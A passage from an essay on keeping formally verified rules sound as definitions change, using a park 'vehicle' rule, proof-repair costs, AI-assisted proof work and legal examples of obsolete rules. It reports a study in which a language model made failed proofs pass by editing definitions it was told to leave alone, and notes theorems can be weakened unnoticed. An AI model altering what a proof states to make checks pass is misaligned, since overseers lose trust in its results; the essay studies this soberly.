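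So Heydari and Leowald are right as long as the list of reasons stays the same. They also acknowledge that the formal descriptions of cases must be detailed enough to capture most of the facts that arise. Doubt may well shrink in an area such as filing deadlines, where new reasons are rare, but it is less likely to shrink in a park where suppliers keep introducing new machines. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) argues that unforeseen conditions are only part of the obstacle to an exhaustive definition, and that the rest lies in the texture of the concepts themselves.

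Courts can also undo a settled answer. In 1992 an American appeals court held that a construction platform was not a "vessel". An appeals court later treated that decision as settling the status of a dredge, but in *Stewart v. Dutra* (2005) the Supreme Court reversed the later ruling and held that the dredge was a vessel. Heydari and Leowald mention the reversal in a footnote. Such a reversal would be serious for a proof-gated system, because every proof that relied on the old classification would lose a premise at once.

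### Patching the definition

To carry out the council's decision, the engineers add a weight limit of their own choosing:

vehicle(x) ↔ motor(x) ∧ (wheels(x) ≥ 2 ∨ mass(x) > 100)

The cargo robot is now a vehicle, and so is the heavy motorised barrow with one wheel.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, set out a test for such changes. A later court may change an earlier rule only by adding restrictions to it, and the new version must still give the original result in every case that relied on the rule. Horty proved that this test binds courts in exactly the same way as the ranking of reasons. The dispatcher's revised rule for admitting machines passes because it admits fewer machines than before and still lets in handcarts and bicycles. The engineers can check past decisions automatically by running every decided case through the new definition.

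They must also find out what the change does to earlier proofs.

| Earlier result | After the patch |
|---|---|
| The handcart is not a vehicle. | Still provable, because it has no motor |
| The cargo robot is not a vehicle. | False, so the old proof must fail |
| No machine admitted to the park has a motor and two or more wheels. | Still true, because the city admits fewer machines |
| Every parcel reaches the park café within 30 minutes. | Possibly false, if the robot was making those deliveries |
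| Every machine allowed on the service road can stop within 5 metres. | Needs a new proof |

Suppose another city rule opens the service road to vehicles only. By classifying the robot as a vehicle to keep it out of the park, the engineers have also let it onto the road, which nobody intended. Widening a term makes prohibitions that use it stricter and permissions that use it looser. It would be safer to leave the definition of "vehicle" unchanged and write a separate predicate for machines that may not enter the park.

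The simplest way to find broken proofs is to run them all again. *Event-B Agent* (2026), a system in which a language model writes and repairs formal models, replays every proof after each change so that it never counts an invalidated proof as a success. Some proofs fail even though the result is still true, because they refer to details that have changed. To detect such failures, *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) introduces a test that rewrites a program, uses the proof assistant Lean to certify that the new version is equivalent to the old one, and checks whether the original proof still works without repair.

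### What it costs to prove things again

Before the recent advances in AI, repairing proofs could take more work than writing the software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has 8,700 lines of program code and about 200,000 lines of proof and supporting material. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that after the developers added one feature, proving the system correct again took around a person-year. It also cites evidence that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement it proves. If the city's exceptions doubled the length of its definition, the proofs might become four times as long.

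AI has made proofs much cheaper. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes AI agents helping to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, in 102 days. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting computers cost extra. People still sent the agents 6,058 prompts, about 59 a day, and the longer ones told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. Verifying a small system from scratch is a different job from repairing the seL4 proofs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a person-year of expert work costs many times $3,000.

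However, an AI that repairs proofs can make a proof succeed by changing what it proves. If an agent raised the city's weight limit from 100 to 1,000 kilograms, the robot's old proof would work again. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model makes unauthorised changes. The model tried to repair 12 failed proofs, three times with each of five ways of organizing the repair, for a total of 180 runs. The proof assistant Isabelle accepted the final version in 144 runs, but in six of those the model had altered text it was supposed to leave alone, which left 138 valid repairs.

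All six came from set-ups in which the model worked in several rounds and could edit the whole file. When it could edit only the body of the proof, it made no unauthorised changes. It made 29 valid repairs in 36 attempts, compared with 31 in the corresponding set-up with access to the whole file. The city should accept that small loss, because a failed repair keeps a machine in the depot, while a changed definition could let a dangerous one into the park.

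An authorised change can also be wrong, so people have to review the new statements. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes such a review for a program that reclaims unused computer memory. The original proof didn't cover data that programs can modify after creating it, so developers used an AI agent to help extend the proof. According to the paper, the main risk is that a theorem has been weakened without anyone noticing, but the review is manageable because the theorems and definitions are far shorter than the proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) likewise says that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but not, by itself, the work needed to trust them.

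### Checking for a new gap

The engineers can use a solver to find a machine that the old and new definitions classify differently. The result will have a motor, fewer than two wheels and a mass above 100 kilograms. The robot and the barrow fit this description, but an engineer may also think of a park worker in a powered lifting suit. If the worker weighs 80 kilograms, the suit weighs 30, and the inventory lists them as one object, the new definition bans the worker from the park.

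The solver won't report cases that both definitions get wrong. For example, a supplier can now build a 99-kilogram walking robot, which both definitions allow. At the cargo robot's speed, it would carry about 111 joules of kinetic energy, 11 times the limit the engineers once considered safe.

Formal specifications can also miss changes altogether. *SWE-Proof* (2026) applied its method for writing specifications to 266 repairs of real Python programs. In 22 of them, the repair changed nothing that the specifications could express. Most of these repairs only renamed or moved code, but some changed side effects that the specifications left out.

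Each correction can lead to another complaint. *How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (2021) tells a story about residents who install an AI to keep vehicles out of their park. The AI recognizes a motorcycle of a make nobody in town has seen, and the residents praise its developer. Then it bans a quiet electric motorcycle, and the residents' president complains that it has misunderstood the rule, which was meant to stop noise.

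Adding an exception after every complaint would produce a long rule that is hard to check. The formula for revising rules in He et al. discourages this. It selects the wording that leaves the least disagreement in the most disputed scenario, but penalizes undesirable features such as excessive length or too many changes to the original.

### How long the law takes

*The governance misspecification problem*, a study by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), collects legal rules that stopped serving their purpose because a term no longer covered the right cases. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a circuit. An object is not in orbit until it has completed a circuit, so the missile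 didn't break the treaty, although it could evade the American early-warning system. In 1979, the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named "fractional orbital missiles".

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed for nearly the opposite reason, because its drafters had described one technology in too much detail. The US Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common and required their makers to pay royalties. The Act's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied music from hard drives, the court ruled that the Act didn't cover the player. The judges recognized that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but they followed its wording. According to LawAI, the law was obsolete in less than six years.

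Numerical limits can be just as fragile. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. By the end of 2000 it had raised the limit six times, to 85,000 million. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could work. Limits of this kind still remained in force until 2006. The city's weight limit has the same weakness, because a supplier could divide a 300-kilogram load among four robots of 75 kilograms walking in a line.

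Lawmakers sometimes repair a rule more quickly. A 2011 Nevada law accidentally defined driverless cars to include ordinary cars with automatic collision avoidance. Commentators soon noticed the mistake, and the legislature replaced the law with one that had a more detailed definition. LawAI chose these examples to illustrate failure, so they don't show how often rules fail or how long a typical repair takes.

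### Which drafting advice carries over

LawAI advises lawmakers to use fewer proxy terms, but admits that this isn't always practical. It thinks "no vehicles in the park" works better than a rule against unreasonably annoying or endangering visitors. Its advice helps the city least, because a verifier needs definite terms.

The study also recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text and marking which terms are proxies. People revising the rule would read such a note, even though a verifier would ignore it. If the definition carried the comment "mass stands for the risk of injury", an engineer who saw an order for 99-kilogram robots would know to raise the matter with the council. He et al. point out that the writers of AI constitutions currently leave no record like the debates and reports that help courts interpret statutes. LawAI found little evidence about whether purpose clauses work,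 although such clauses have been key to several important court decisions.

Regular review carries over best. LawAI warns that government agencies often treat it as a formality, but the dispatcher's log could trigger a review when something has changed. The city might require one whenever the dispatcher first admits a new type of machine, or when one machine in 20 weighs between 90 and 100 kilograms. The first condition would have alerted the council to the cargo robot on its first delivery.

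Finally, LawAI advises updating rules quickly. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the chipmaker Nvidia modified two products to stay within the limits. A year later the department issued a new rule that covered the modified chips. The department waived the usual 30-day wait, so the rule took effect in less than a week.

How soon the city can safely install a new definition depends on whether it admits more machines or fewer. If the engineers use a separate predicate that only keeps more machines out of the park, every proof that the admitted machines are safe still holds, so they can apply the restriction at once and recheck the promises about delivery times later. If the council decides to admit powered wheelchairs, the engineers have to finish the new safety proofs before the new definition takes effect.
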